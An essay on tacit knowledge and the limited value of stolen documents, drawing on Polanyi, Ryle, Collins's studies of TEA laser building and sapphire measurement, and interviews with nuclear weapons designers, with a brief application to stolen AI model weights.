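# Tacit knowledge and the limits of stolen documents, from nuclear weapons to AI model weights

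## Tacit knowledge and the argument about stolen documents

Tacit knowledge is practical knowledge that people have not put fully into words or symbols, and perhaps cannot. People learn it mainly from one another, through practice. Historians and sociologists of science have used the idea to explain why a laboratory, company or government with a full set of documents may still struggle to make what the documents describe. This is especially hard when the documents are stolen, because a thief usually cannot ask the author what went wrong.

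A thief who targets a factory that makes precision pumps could copy the recipe, meaning the drawings, parts lists and assembly instructions. He could also steal a finished pump, or hire away a fitter who has built pumps there for fifteen years. The recipe costs almost nothing to duplicate, and a copy is as good as the original, but the thief still has to build the pump. A finished pump, which historians of technology would call an artefact, works on the day it arrives. To make a second, though, the thief must take the first apart and measure it, which is called reverse engineering. The fitter can build more pumps and teach other people to build them, but she can't be copied and may refuse to come.

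The recipe is explicit knowledge, meaning information or instructions that someone can write down and others can then store, copy and share without her. Whatever else the fitter knows is tacit. That includes both tricks nobody has bothered to write down and tricks nobody could. The difference matters to a thief because a longer manual would supply only the first kind.

### Knowing how, and being able to say how

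In *The Tacit Dimension*, the chemist Michael Polanyi started from the idea that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) illustrates this with a cyclist who knows how to keep her balance but cannot say how she does it. She can ride even if her theory of how she does it is wrong. Polanyi argued that she relies on many small muscular acts while her attention is on the ride. If she turns her attention to the acts themselves, she rides worse, and if she attended to nothing else, she could not ride at all.

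Polanyi applied this idea to recognition as well as physical skill. A medical student who has learned the textbook symptoms must still learn to recognise them at the bedside, and a taxonomist needs years of practice before he can classify new insects. Another of Polanyi's examples is Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic bomb documents to the Soviet Union. When investigators showed Fuchs pictures of a suspected accomplice named Gold, he hesitated. He recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking about.

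Polanyi agreed that studying a skill and breaking it into movements helps in training, but he thought such studies always incomplete, since a learner who has mastered every movement must still find the knack of putting them together. He also denied that people's ability to teach a skill shows that they can put all of it into words. Teaching works, he argued, only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher did not manage to tell him. A thief with a stolen manual has to make the same discovery without a teacher who could see his mistakes.

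The idea of tacit knowledge had a political use from the start. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, traces it to Polanyi's fear that states, especially Nazi Germany and Stalinist Russia, had endangered the freedom of science. If the knowledge science depends on is too personal for a state to possess, then only working scientists can manage science. Polanyi therefore had a reason to estimate high when judging how much knowledge can't be put into words. How much of a given technology depends on such knowledge has to be determined case by case.

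Gilbert Ryle, a philosopher at Oxford, had already made a related distinction in the 1940s, between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) asked what truths a clever chess player knows that would be news to his stupid opponent. Suppose the clever player passes on every rule and tactical maxim he can think of, and the opponent learns them all by heart. The opponent may still play badly, because the right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, or he may not see how to apply it. Giving him a further maxim about when to use the others doesn't solve the problem, because he then has to apply that one too, and so on forever. Ryle concluded that knowing how cannot consist of knowing more facts.

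He did not think skill was mysterious. He accepted that when a person knows how to cook omelettes, it is always possible in principle to explain why she tends to succeed. So somebody could write a correct and complete account of her method, but a person who read it might still be unable to cook a good omelette.

Most philosophers sided with Ryle until 2001, when Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that "knowing how" is a kind of "knowing that". On the simplest version of their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes it, to know how to do a task is to know, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it. The obvious objection is that a beginner can know this about swimming without knowing how to swim. Her instructor points to a swimmer and tells her truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too," and she believes it, but she still can't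 swim. Defenders of the view answer that she knows the fact only by observation, while a person who can swim knows it under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics find that phrase obscure, or suspect that it is just another name for Ryle's knowing how. Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparison with a computer program, which breaks a task into steps small enough for the system to carry out. On her account, a person grasps a task practically when she grasps it through instructions she can execute.

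We can answer the question about theft without settling this dispute, because nobody in it thinks the beginner can swim. Whether she lacks an ability or a fact that can only be grasped in a practical way, she will have to practise to get it. Stanley and Krakauer (2013) defend the place of facts in motor skill in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, but they also hold that skilled activity needs acuity as well as knowledge and that both grow with practice. Ryle later wrote, in a line quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". A thief can acquire truths quickly through a burglary or a download, but not procedures, because inculcation is gradual.

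### The argument in its strong and weak forms

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument about stolen documents runs like this:

1. A working capability depends on skill that the documents do not contain.
2. A thief who has only the documents must regain that skill, through his own practice or by getting hold of people who have it.
3. Regaining it takes substantial time and money.
4. So stolen documents shorten a programme by less than their content suggests.

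Whether the first premise holds depends on the thief as well as on the documents. In Pavese's model, which is useful here even to readers who reject its philosophy, instructions are complete only for someone who can already perform their smallest steps. Dennis points out that nearly every technically minded young man in interwar America built amateur radios, and so came to physics already able to solder, find the fault in a vacuum tube and read a circuit diagram. A wartime document that called for a circuit did not need to explain these skills to him. The same document would have been less complete for readers in a country without the hobby. The makers of the first atomic bomb, like a thief new to the work, had never built one. They drew on what Dennis calls precursor fields, from metallurgy to experimental physics.

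His evidence for the second premise is the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that E.O. Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers on it, but people who tried to build one elsewhere often failed unless they had one of his students to help. Merle Tuve, one of the outstanding experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron in Washington would work. This is decent evidence, because a group that publishes freely and sends out its students is unlikely to be withholding key details. But he is summarizing other people's histories, and he doesn't count how many people succeeded from the papers alone.

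The argument is that stolen plans save less time than a reader of them would expect. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a country would need ten years to develop a weapon from nothing. Someone who saw the stolen plans might expect it to need only three years with them, just long enough to buy the parts and follow the instructions. If it actually takes seven, the plans have saved three years, four fewer than expected. A copier's slow progress therefore does not prove that the plans were worthless.

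The stronger claim that copying always fails without the original practitioners is wrong, at least for nuclear weapons. If tacit knowledge could move only with the people who held it, hardly any country after the first would have succeeded in building them, but several did. The claim might still hold for a thief with too few related skills even to start practising. Dennis doubts, for instance, that anyone in Libya could have used the complete weapons-making system that the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan apparently promised the country.

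Dennis himself holds the weak version. He writes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but that a programme without it is likely to fail more often in its early stages, cost more through trial and error, and take longer. He calls this lack a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. Even a delay is valuable to an intelligence service, because it gives governments time to try diplomacy or economic pressure.

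The weak version is hard to refute, because almost every copier is late by some standard and a believer can attribute any delay to missing skill. Dennis, who writes as a private citizen with no access to classified material, reads the published histories this way and does not measure the effect. To be worth testing, the claim has to predict more than delay. It should predict failures that happen even though the materials and equipment are in order, and that stop once somebody has practised enough or an experienced person arrives. A copier who had the plant and the materials and succeeded at the first attempt from documents alone would count against it.

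### Skill that moves into machines

What counts as tacit also changes over time, so an answer that was right when a technology was new can be wrong later. Dennis's example is the polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, a method for making many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA. In the early days, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands", one person with enough training and experience to make the reaction work. Then suppliers standardised the technique and built it into equipment. A laboratory now buys a PCR machine as it would any other sophisticated instrument, and its staff need training on that machine but do not need to have studied under Kary Mullis, who invented the method.

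This is codification, which turns practical skill into written instructions, standards, software or machines that other people can use. It also happened with accelerators. The early device required a Berkeley graduate, but manufacturers can now buy a descendant of it, the synchrotron, to make computer chips.

In both cases, designers built equipment with which an ordinary person could get the same result as the technician with golden hands. They could do this without learning exactly what the technician had been doing, so nobody had to put the skill into words, which Polanyi thought impossible. Knowledge can therefore remain tacit while the need for it disappears. This means the first premise of the argument about theft holds only until such equipment is available. A stolen protocol that was useless without the right technician then becomes quite useful to a thief who can order the machine.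 The thief still depends on whoever sells it, and a government that has lost control of the document may still have some control over the sale.

Dennis gives no failure rates for early PCR and no dates for the change, so the example shows the direction of the change but not its speed. PCR also had thousands of laboratories waiting to buy. Nuclear weapons have never had that many customers, so there is less reason to expect a firm to turn the difficult steps into a product.

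### Other reasons a copier may be late

A copier may be late for reasons unrelated to skill, and Dennis's article is a good source of such reasons, even where he does not treat them as objections to his own argument.

The copier may lack materials, such as the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear programme needs. In 1945 the United States had the most experienced bomb builders in the world, but after a year of running its separation plant it had only enough uranium 235 for the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, knew how to build another, but the country could not have had a second uranium bomb before January 1946.

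The copier may also lack an industry. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's documents but still had to build an entire nuclear industry, which took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Dennis adds that Soviet engineers had to reinvent American tacit knowledge, and they may well have done, but they did this while the industry was being built. If reactors and separation plants take four years to build regardless of what anyone knows, and the metallurgists learn their craft in that time, then their initial lack of skill doesn't lengthen the programme. Missing skill explains a delay only if the rest of the programme had to wait for it. We can't tell whether it did from the programme's total length, and histories seldom report which task held up the others.

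Poor management is a third possible cause of delay. Before 1940 a Uranium Committee under the director of the National Bureau of Standards ran the American effort and achieved little, although American physicists had quickly confirmed nuclear fission when the news arrived from Europe. The work became serious under Vannevar Bush's National Defense Research Committee, and later under General Leslie Groves, who had just built the Pentagon. A copier with good documents and good scientists but no manager like Groves might lose years. Running a huge project is also a skill learned by doing, but counting it as tacit knowledge here would make the argument uninteresting. The argument concerns skill in making the particular thing, and a copier could hire a capable administrator who had never seen a bomb.

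Finally, a copier may fail because someone deliberately withheld information or supplied faulty equipment. The Smyth Report, the American government's official account of the bomb project, published in 1945, contained much about the uranium weapon and little about the plutonium one. The chemistry and machining of plutonium were among the real secrets. Dennis also suggests that Khan might have sold slightly defective equipment to buyers who could not tell. A copier who failed for either reason would have lacked explicit knowledge or a working part, rather than tacit knowledge.

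The sociologist Harry Collins separates tacit knowledge that people merely have not said from tacit knowledge that is hard to say because of how bodies and societies work. He counts withheld knowledge as a weak kind of tacit knowledge. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book, Taber (2013) objects that this stretches the word, because if I choose not to tell you something, my knowledge of it is explicit and you are simply ignorant of it. Taber's usage is better for the question of theft, because a secret withheld from one document may be written in another that a more thorough thief can steal.

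Anyone who copies a finished technology knows that it can be built, which the first builders did not. That alone should make copiers faster, whether or not they have stolen anything, and it can hide the delay caused by missing skill. So comparing a copier's schedule with the original one cannot by itself confirm or refute the argument. The clearest evidence would come from comparing people who have the same documents, materials and equipment and differ only in whether an experienced practitioner is present.

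### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine what an AI model outputs for a given input. They do not fit neatly into any of the categories from the pump factory. A thief can copy a weights file as cheaply and exactly as a drawing, but he does not have to understand it and carry it out himself. Once he loads it onto suitable chips, the model does the work, as the finished pump would, and he can make a second one by copying the file again, without taking anything apart. The model's abilities, such as writing a program or translating a contract, look more like the fitter's skill than like anything in her manual. Training has put a capability into a form that people can copy without anyone having to put it into words. This goes a step beyond the PCR machine, since somebody still has to manufacture each PCR machine.

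The resemblance to the fitter is only partial, because she can build the next pump, while the weights alone do not give a thief the developer's knowledge of how to train the next model. That knowledge is in the developer's code, its notes and the heads of its staff. The first premise of the argument therefore has to be assessed separately for running the stolen model and for building its successor.

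## Fieldwork on laser building and sapphire measurement

In the early 1970s, Harry Collins studied British physics laboratories, several of which were trying to build the same new laser. His study came close to comparing people with and without an experienced practitioner's help. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reported that nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone. In 1999 he watched a team in Glasgow try to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals, which let him see more closely what people learn from visits that they don't learn from reading.

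### A laser that nobody built from the literature

A TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. In the late 1960s many laboratories wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power out of them. But at high pressure, the electric current that excites the gas tends to jump across it in an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory prevented this by sending the current across the laser's axis rather than along it, in pulses too short for an arc to build up. Its first laser worked early in 1968 but stayed secret until early 1970, when nobody else had run a gas laser above about half an atmosphere.

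Lack of money or materials explains little of what followed. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. Two were government laboratories, including a defence laboratory he calls Grimbledon, and five were university departments. He found them by snowball sampling, asking each laboratory for the names of others. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain. Success was easy to judge, because a TEA laser either works or doesn't. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke.

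Several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, and all had failed. Collins counted preprints and internal reports as written sources, as well as published articles. Apart from the Canadian inventors, the laboratories he studied learned to build the laser by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had a working one, or through people who moved between the two. He drew these transfers as a network of twelve links, four of which involved somebody moving for a long period, for example on a visiting fellowship or a student placement.

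The informant also had to have built the laser himself. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Although he mentions them only in a footnote, these failures bear more directly on theft than anything else in the study, because such a go-between is in much the same position as a thief with a complete file.

The eight links without a long-term move, however, are at least slight evidence that some of what the learners lacked could in principle have been written down, since whatever passes over a telephone can be put into words. But somebody had to know that it was worth writing down, and the experts often didn't. One of the laser's developers told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

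### A lead, some electrodes and a failed copy

The example Collins now gives most often is the lead that connects the laser's capacitor to the upper of two electrodes. The capacitor, which stores the charge for each pulse, is large and heavy, and he explained in the interview with Physics Today that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench. The lead then had to be long, and a long lead has a high inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current. The laser depends on very short pulses and will not work with such a lead. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, because that was what they had seen.

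A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart to put them, so the builders who failed had followed their diagrams correctly. Those who succeeded didn't necessarily understand any more, and Collins has written that they copied the short lead "without knowing why". Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether this should count as knowledge at all, since nobody involved seems to have known anything about the lead. That is a fair objection to the label, but a thief who uses a long lead will fail either way. If people can copy the right length without understanding it, a scale drawing, a photograph or a stolen laser might work as well as a visit.

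The electrodes posed a different problem, because the document specified more precision than the laser needed. One model of the laser had electrodes with a curved shape called the Rogowski profile. The laboratory that designed it handed out equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. But lasers worked perfectly well at another British laboratory, which shaped the electrodes roughly with templates and a file, and at an American one, which used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

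Collins estimates that the laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The knowledge it lacked can be stated in one sentence (the shape need not be exact), and a competitor in the same country could have supplied it. British universities rarely helped each other, mainly because they saw each other as rivals.

The last of these cases is the hardest to interpret. A British group that had entered the field too recently to be in the sample built what looked to them like an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. The copy never worked, and they gave up without finding out why. This is the best evidence in the study that imitation can fail even when the copier reproduces everything he can see. But Collins reports it in a few lines and does not say how closely the group had examined the original. TEA lasers were also unreliable. Another physicist told him that laboratories seldom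 demonstrated their big ones because they worked perhaps one day in five.

### How much the laser study shows

The study covers only a dozen laboratories and one device. Collins found the British laboratories by snowball sampling, which could have biased the result. This method finds laboratories that other laboratories have heard of, so it would miss a physicist who had built the laser alone from the journals and told nobody. Collins therefore looked for isolated builders in three other ways: a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a check of research grant applications and a search for papers that cited the original ones. None turned up a new laboratory, but they found only three, four and one, respectively, of the seven he already knew about. If an isolated builder had the same chance as the known laboratories of appearing in each check, and the checks were independent,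 all three would have missed that builder about one time in five.

A more serious difficulty was that people were holding things back. In the 2021 interview Collins remembered "very good information in the journals", but in his 1974 paper, written at the time, some of the physicists said that the early articles would have misled a builder more than they helped. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists were also guarded with visitors, and one said he had always told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Some laboratories showed only part of the apparatus. Others answered every question but volunteered nothing, which worked because a visitor who doesn't know what matters won't ask about it.

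So when a laboratory failed to build the laser from published articles, we can't tell whether it lacked tacit knowledge or the articles had left out details that could have been written down. The internal reports are better evidence, because their writers had less reason to withhold information. But Collins does not say how detailed the reports were or how many of the failed attempts used them. The Canadian firms that bought the right to manufacture the laser got engineers' drawings, but they also got continuing consultancy, so they never had to rely on the drawings.

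By 1974 a much better document existed, an article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* with scale drawings, electrical layouts, photographs, instructions for making the special cutting tool and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory had started to build a laser from it, and Collins wrote that the outcome "should be interesting". In *Changing Order*, Collins (1985) repeated his general finding that no scientist succeeded "by using only information found in published or other written sources". The book's summary of results does not mention the American attempt.

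Even a success would have been hard to classify, because the Americans began by telephoning the people who wrote the instructions to check the tolerances. After the call they decided to machine the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to have another workshop do it. Their instructions were about as full as anybody could ask for, yet they still had a question, and a thief with the same question would usually have nobody to call.

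Collins qualified his result, accepting that a laboratory might build the laser from publications or reinvent it without reading anything. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version, so a capable group without the inventors' know-how was not necessarily far behind.

### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

From about 1980, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University reported unusually high values for the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. Q describes how long an object keeps ringing after something sets it vibrating. The team claimed values up to 400 million at room temperature. Western physicists became interested because mirrors made from a material with a very high Q would reduce the noise in gravitational-wave detectors. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match the Moscow results, but none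 got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

Q equals π times the frequency of a vibration times the time the vibration takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its starting size. The crystals vibrated around 40,000 times a second, so the Russian figure means the vibration took about 53 minutes to shrink that much, and the best Western figure means it took less than seven.

To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it and pumps the air out of the chamber. An electric field sets the crystal ringing, and the experimenter uses a laser to watch the vibration die away. Energy can leak out through the thread, the clamp, the contact between thread and crystal, or the remaining air, and every leak makes Q look lower than it is. The experimenter therefore can't tell from a low reading alone whether the crystal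 is poor or the experiment was clumsy.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how the Glasgow group finally measured a high Q in sapphire. In the summer of 1998 some members spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group worked on it for three weeks with twenty different suspensions without getting a Q above 20 million. When they wrote to tell him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, the team worked 90 hours in a week, and in mid-June they measured a Q above 100 million. A sample grown in America gave a similar result. A Glasgow physicist who had worked alongside Checkhov later repeated the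 measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The Glasgow physicists had changed their methods a good deal by then. Checkhov had given them very fine Chinese silk to replace their steel piano wire, and he hung the crystal on the shortest threads he could instead of the long ones they had used. They had pumped the chamber for two and a half hours before every run. He took half as long and put up with a worse vacuum, saving the best vacuum for a final measurement. He greased the thread with lard, or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The leader of the group thought the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to accept a value after it had come up several times in a morning, whereas Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed one.

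Some of this had been in print for years. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues, published in English in 1985, recommends a fatty film, such as pork fat, between the thread and the crystal. It also has a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread. A reader could easily take the diagram as a sketch and the pork fat as a minor detail.

Collins attributes "at least some of this delay" to the failure to pass on tacit knowledge, but that failure does not explain the whole twenty years. Western groups had been trying for only part of that time. The Cold War had kept the two communities apart, many Western physicists doubted the result, and the Russians did not dispel the idea that they had special crystals grown for the military. The American-grown sample counts against special crystals as an explanation. But Checkhov brought a new crystal on his second visit, when he also taught for a second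 week, so the effect of the teaching can't be separated from that of the crystal. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result using tungsten wire. If so, a capable laboratory could repeat the result without Checkhov, though it took until the same summer.

### Withheld, unnoticed and unsayable

From the sapphire case Collins drew a list of five kinds of knowledge that personal contact can pass on when documents have not.

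| Kind | Why the document lacks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | What laser builders left out when they answered only the questions visitors asked |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise that it needs saying, and the learner doesn't know to ask | How short to make the thread |
| Ostensive | Words and pictures don't convey it, but pointing or demonstrating does | How much grease to leave on the crystal |
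| Unrecognised | Neither side knows that it matters | The short capacitor lead |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how, and perhaps nobody can find out | Forming acceptable sentences in one's own language |

The two laser examples are not in Collins's 2001 article, but they fit his definitions more neatly than much of the sapphire evidence. He puts the greasing under three kinds and isn't sure whether the vacuum belongs with concealed knowledge or mismatched salience. He found no uncognisable knowledge passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups were already trained physicists who shared a scientific language.

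In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins replaced the list with three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, for social reasons such as rivalry or not knowing what the other person needs. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to touch-type or cycle, depends on the human body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge, which includes command of a language, belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in that society. Thornton reports that Collins calls these weak, medium and strong, according to how hard they are to make explicit.

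The collective category is controversial. Turner (2013) argues in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* that it inherits an old confusion between logical necessity and facts about groups. That dispute matters little when one trained physicist steals from another, since both already belong to the relevant society. Lynch (2013) notes in *At the margins of tacit knowledge* that Collins finds relational knowledge, which includes secrets, less theoretically interesting than collective knowledge. But relational knowledge matters far more to a thief, because it is the part he has some hope of finding on paper.

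How much of the missing knowledge a thief finds in stolen files depends on why the published papers lack it. If a laboratory left something out of its articles to stay ahead of rivals, it may well have written the same thing down for its own use. The Glasgow group spent three weeks on a sapphire crystal whose true quality was recorded in a Moscow notebook, and somebody with a copy of that notebook could have spared them the work. The Glasgow notebook recorded whose skin grease was on which thread, in entries such as "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease". No journal would print that, but a thief could learn from it that the grease mattered and that some people's worked better than others'. Someone who has taken the internal files therefore faces less difficulty than the failures of laser builders with only journal articles suggest.

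Someone with a laboratory's private files would also learn how hard the work was. Collins suggests that scientists should report how many months and runs a result took, since a person who expects to succeed in an afternoon will give up too early. A physicist told him that starting a helium-neon laser takes so much patience that you would never believe it could work unless you already knew that it did. The Glasgow team kept going through months of failure because they had come to trust Checkhov. Reading a laboratory's private record of its successes gives someone a similar reason to persist.

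Files are less likely to contain knowledge that nobody has noticed, at least as an instruction, because people don't write warnings about dangers they haven't seen. They can still record it by accident. A scale drawing of a working laser shows a short lead whether or not the draughtsman knew that the length mattered, and a thief who copies the drawing exactly will get it right. If he moves the capacitor to suit his bench, or buys a different transformer, he may lose something that neither he nor his victim knew was important. Collins's 1974 paper mentions a laser whose success depended on the inductance of its transformer, a part that people then thought insignificant. Only an experienced man from the Canadian laboratory noticed this. A thief therefore has a reason to copy every detail, which is difficult if he can't buy the same parts.

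Files won't give a thief knowledge that really can't be put into words, however many he steals. The Glasgow physicist who greased the threads could tell from the look of the band on the crystal whether there was too much or too little grease, but he couldn't specify an amount. He had learned this by greasing threads repeatedly and seeing what readings he got. A thief can learn the same way if he has a reliable test of success. If he were building a laser, he would soon know whether an attempt had worked, though not why it had failed. To measure sapphire, he would first need a crystal he knew to be good, or he might spend weeks correcting a sound technique.

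Nearly everything Collins describes, including the lead and the lard, turned out to be easy enough to say. This doesn't show that the unsayable part is small, because he could only describe what somebody had eventually put into words. Nobody ever found out what was wrong with the exact copy that never worked, so that fault isn't on his list.

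## Interviews with weapons makers and the loss of old skills

Collins could watch physicists in a laboratory struggle to get a reading, but outsiders cannot observe work in a nuclear weapons programme this way. To learn how far bomb makers depend on tacit knowledge, researchers have mostly had to ask them. The best-known attempt is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by MacKenzie and Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and its Californian rival, Livermore. They neither had nor sought security clearance, so they discussed how designers work and not the features of any particular weapon. They compared what they heard with the wartime history of Los Alamos and the histories of later programmes.

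### From 43 people to 3,000

During the war, some physicists badly underestimated the work needed to build an atomic bomb. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, wrote that three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems of designing one. That autumn the physicist John Manley planned a laboratory of 43 people: eighteen physicists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. Oppenheimer enlarged the plan only slightly. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised his friend Edward Teller not to join, because he thought the rest would be "easy and obvious" once the factories had produced the nuclear material. Less than three years after Manley made his plan, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000.

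Tacit knowledge does not account for all of this growth. Los Alamos also took on some work that the planners had meant to do elsewhere, and its scientists lacked some facts. In 1944 they discovered that one of their materials had an unexpected property, and they had to abandon a design. Another country with a stolen copy of that measurement would have avoided the same mistake.

Most of the remaining work was practical engineering, and it was too varied for a small group. The laboratory hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were used to handling tiny samples. The theorists had to work in a branch of physics that few of them knew, and their first efforts were "too formal and mathematical". They gained much of their intuition for the subject by talking to Geoffrey Taylor, a British visitor with long experience in it.

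MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the physicists may have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, that someone could have looked up. They think the historical record counts against this, but the historians who wrote it were not investigating whether the missing knowledge was tacit or explicit.

The growth of Los Alamos shows how much work it took to get from the idea of the bomb to a working weapon. When the laboratory opened in 1943, the physicist Robert Serber could explain the idea to new recruits in five lectures. By 1945 the laboratory's files contained far more than that. We can therefore use its history to judge how much work a thief would have had left with only Serber's lectures, but it is much less useful for judging how much he would have had left with the files.

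### Codes, tests and judgement

By the late 1980s weapons design had become routine, and some of the staff found it dull. The designers' computer programs, which they called codes, had between 100,000 and a million lines. Even with these codes, the designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi, they still needed personal judgement. One said that they couldn't even write down all the relevant equations, let alone solve them. By one estimate, the codes explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half.

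Designers therefore calibrated the codes against nuclear tests, adjusting them to fit the measurements. They would not use a new code until it reproduced the results of earlier tests. Even so, they called a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent of the yield, the energy the explosion released. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. A test could not show the reason, because it mostly measured the combined result of everything that happened in a very short time, and several different models might fit that result.

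The designers relied on judgement to fill the gap. An experienced designer had a feel for which parts of a code to trust and how much difference a change in materials or temperature would make. Interviewees said that a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another, evidently using a different standard of who was good, counted about seventy.

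One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook. He gave up because, he said, "It's too dynamic."

Manufacturing also depended on people who knew more than the specifications contained. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an expert account saying that the documentation had "never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and that workers in the plants learned to make up for what it left out. If a part had a nick or a scratch, plant workers asked the designers whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. A thief with only the drawings could reject every scratched part, but the Americans had found that prohibitively expensive.

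### Whether to believe the designers

The designers had a strong motive to say that documents and computers were not enough. For years they had been resisting proposals to ban nuclear tests, and if the computer codes were adequate, the country would need fewer tests and perhaps fewer designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognise this, but they point out that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a test ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge. The computer specialists didn't claim that the codes were sufficient either, though they might have gained prestige by doing so, and some gave good reasons for thinking the codes inadequate.

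This makes it unlikely that the designers invented their claims about unwritten knowledge to protect their jobs, but they may still have been wrong about how much of their knowledge nobody could write down. The man who gave up on his textbook was dissatisfied with it, but he never finished it, so he could not test it by giving it to a capable novice. Experts may also be poor judges of what a novice needs. Collins's laser builders often did not know which details mattered, so they could have overestimated or underestimated how much a reader would miss.

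Interviews are better evidence for what interviewees can observe directly, such as how long recruits took to become useful or how often predictions were wrong. These observations don't explain why training took so long. Designers learned partly through tests, and a test could take years to prepare, so recruits may have spent some of the ten years waiting.

Nearly all the interviewees had also spent their careers on sophisticated weapons. Military demands had pushed these designs close to the point where a small change could make them fail. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that simpler weapons leave more room for error and that the role of judgement in designing them is more open to dispute. A thief content with a simple weapon might therefore need less of the designers' skill than the interviews suggest.

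At first glance, Livermore's early history seems to test how useful documents are without the people who wrote them. When the laboratory opened in 1952, staff with the right clearance could read what Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon, and bad feeling between the laboratories made it hard to work together in person. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed. The first left the tower that held the device standing, and Los Alamos photographers photographed it before Livermore's staff could pull it down with a Jeep. Livermore's first successful test was in March 1955.

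However, Livermore deliberately chose not to copy Los Alamos, so its failures may show only that new designs are risky. The first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded, although most of those countries had little or no contact with experienced designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this as evidence against the strong view that tacit knowledge can be passed on only by people who have it. In support of their own argument, they note that every later programme whose dates they could establish took longer than the original American one, including the Soviet and British programmes, which set out to copy it.

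### Uninventing the bomb

A society can lose a skill if the last people who have it die without teaching anyone, though it can hardly lose explicit knowledge once many people have copies. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if weapons design ceased and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. They had in mind a gap of perhaps two generations. Diagrams, instructions and even finished weapons might survive, but anyone making new weapons would have to reinvent much of the process. In an article for The Independent, they wrote that people could build nuclear weapons again after disarmament, but that it would be much harder than most people think.

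They compare this with archaeologists who have taught themselves to make stone tools. The archaeologists believe they have recovered the skill of Stone Age toolmakers, but they can't be sure they work the same way. People who inherited a weapons archive after two generations would, much like a thief, have plenty of documents but nobody who had done the work.

MacKenzie and Spinardi make three concessions:

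1. The new builders would know that the task was possible, which would encourage them and help them decide where to concentrate their efforts.
2. They could learn some of the relevant skills elsewhere, for example in the civilian nuclear power industry or in other military work.
3. Earlier programmes may have been needlessly elaborate, and nobody can rule out a simpler route to a crude weapon.

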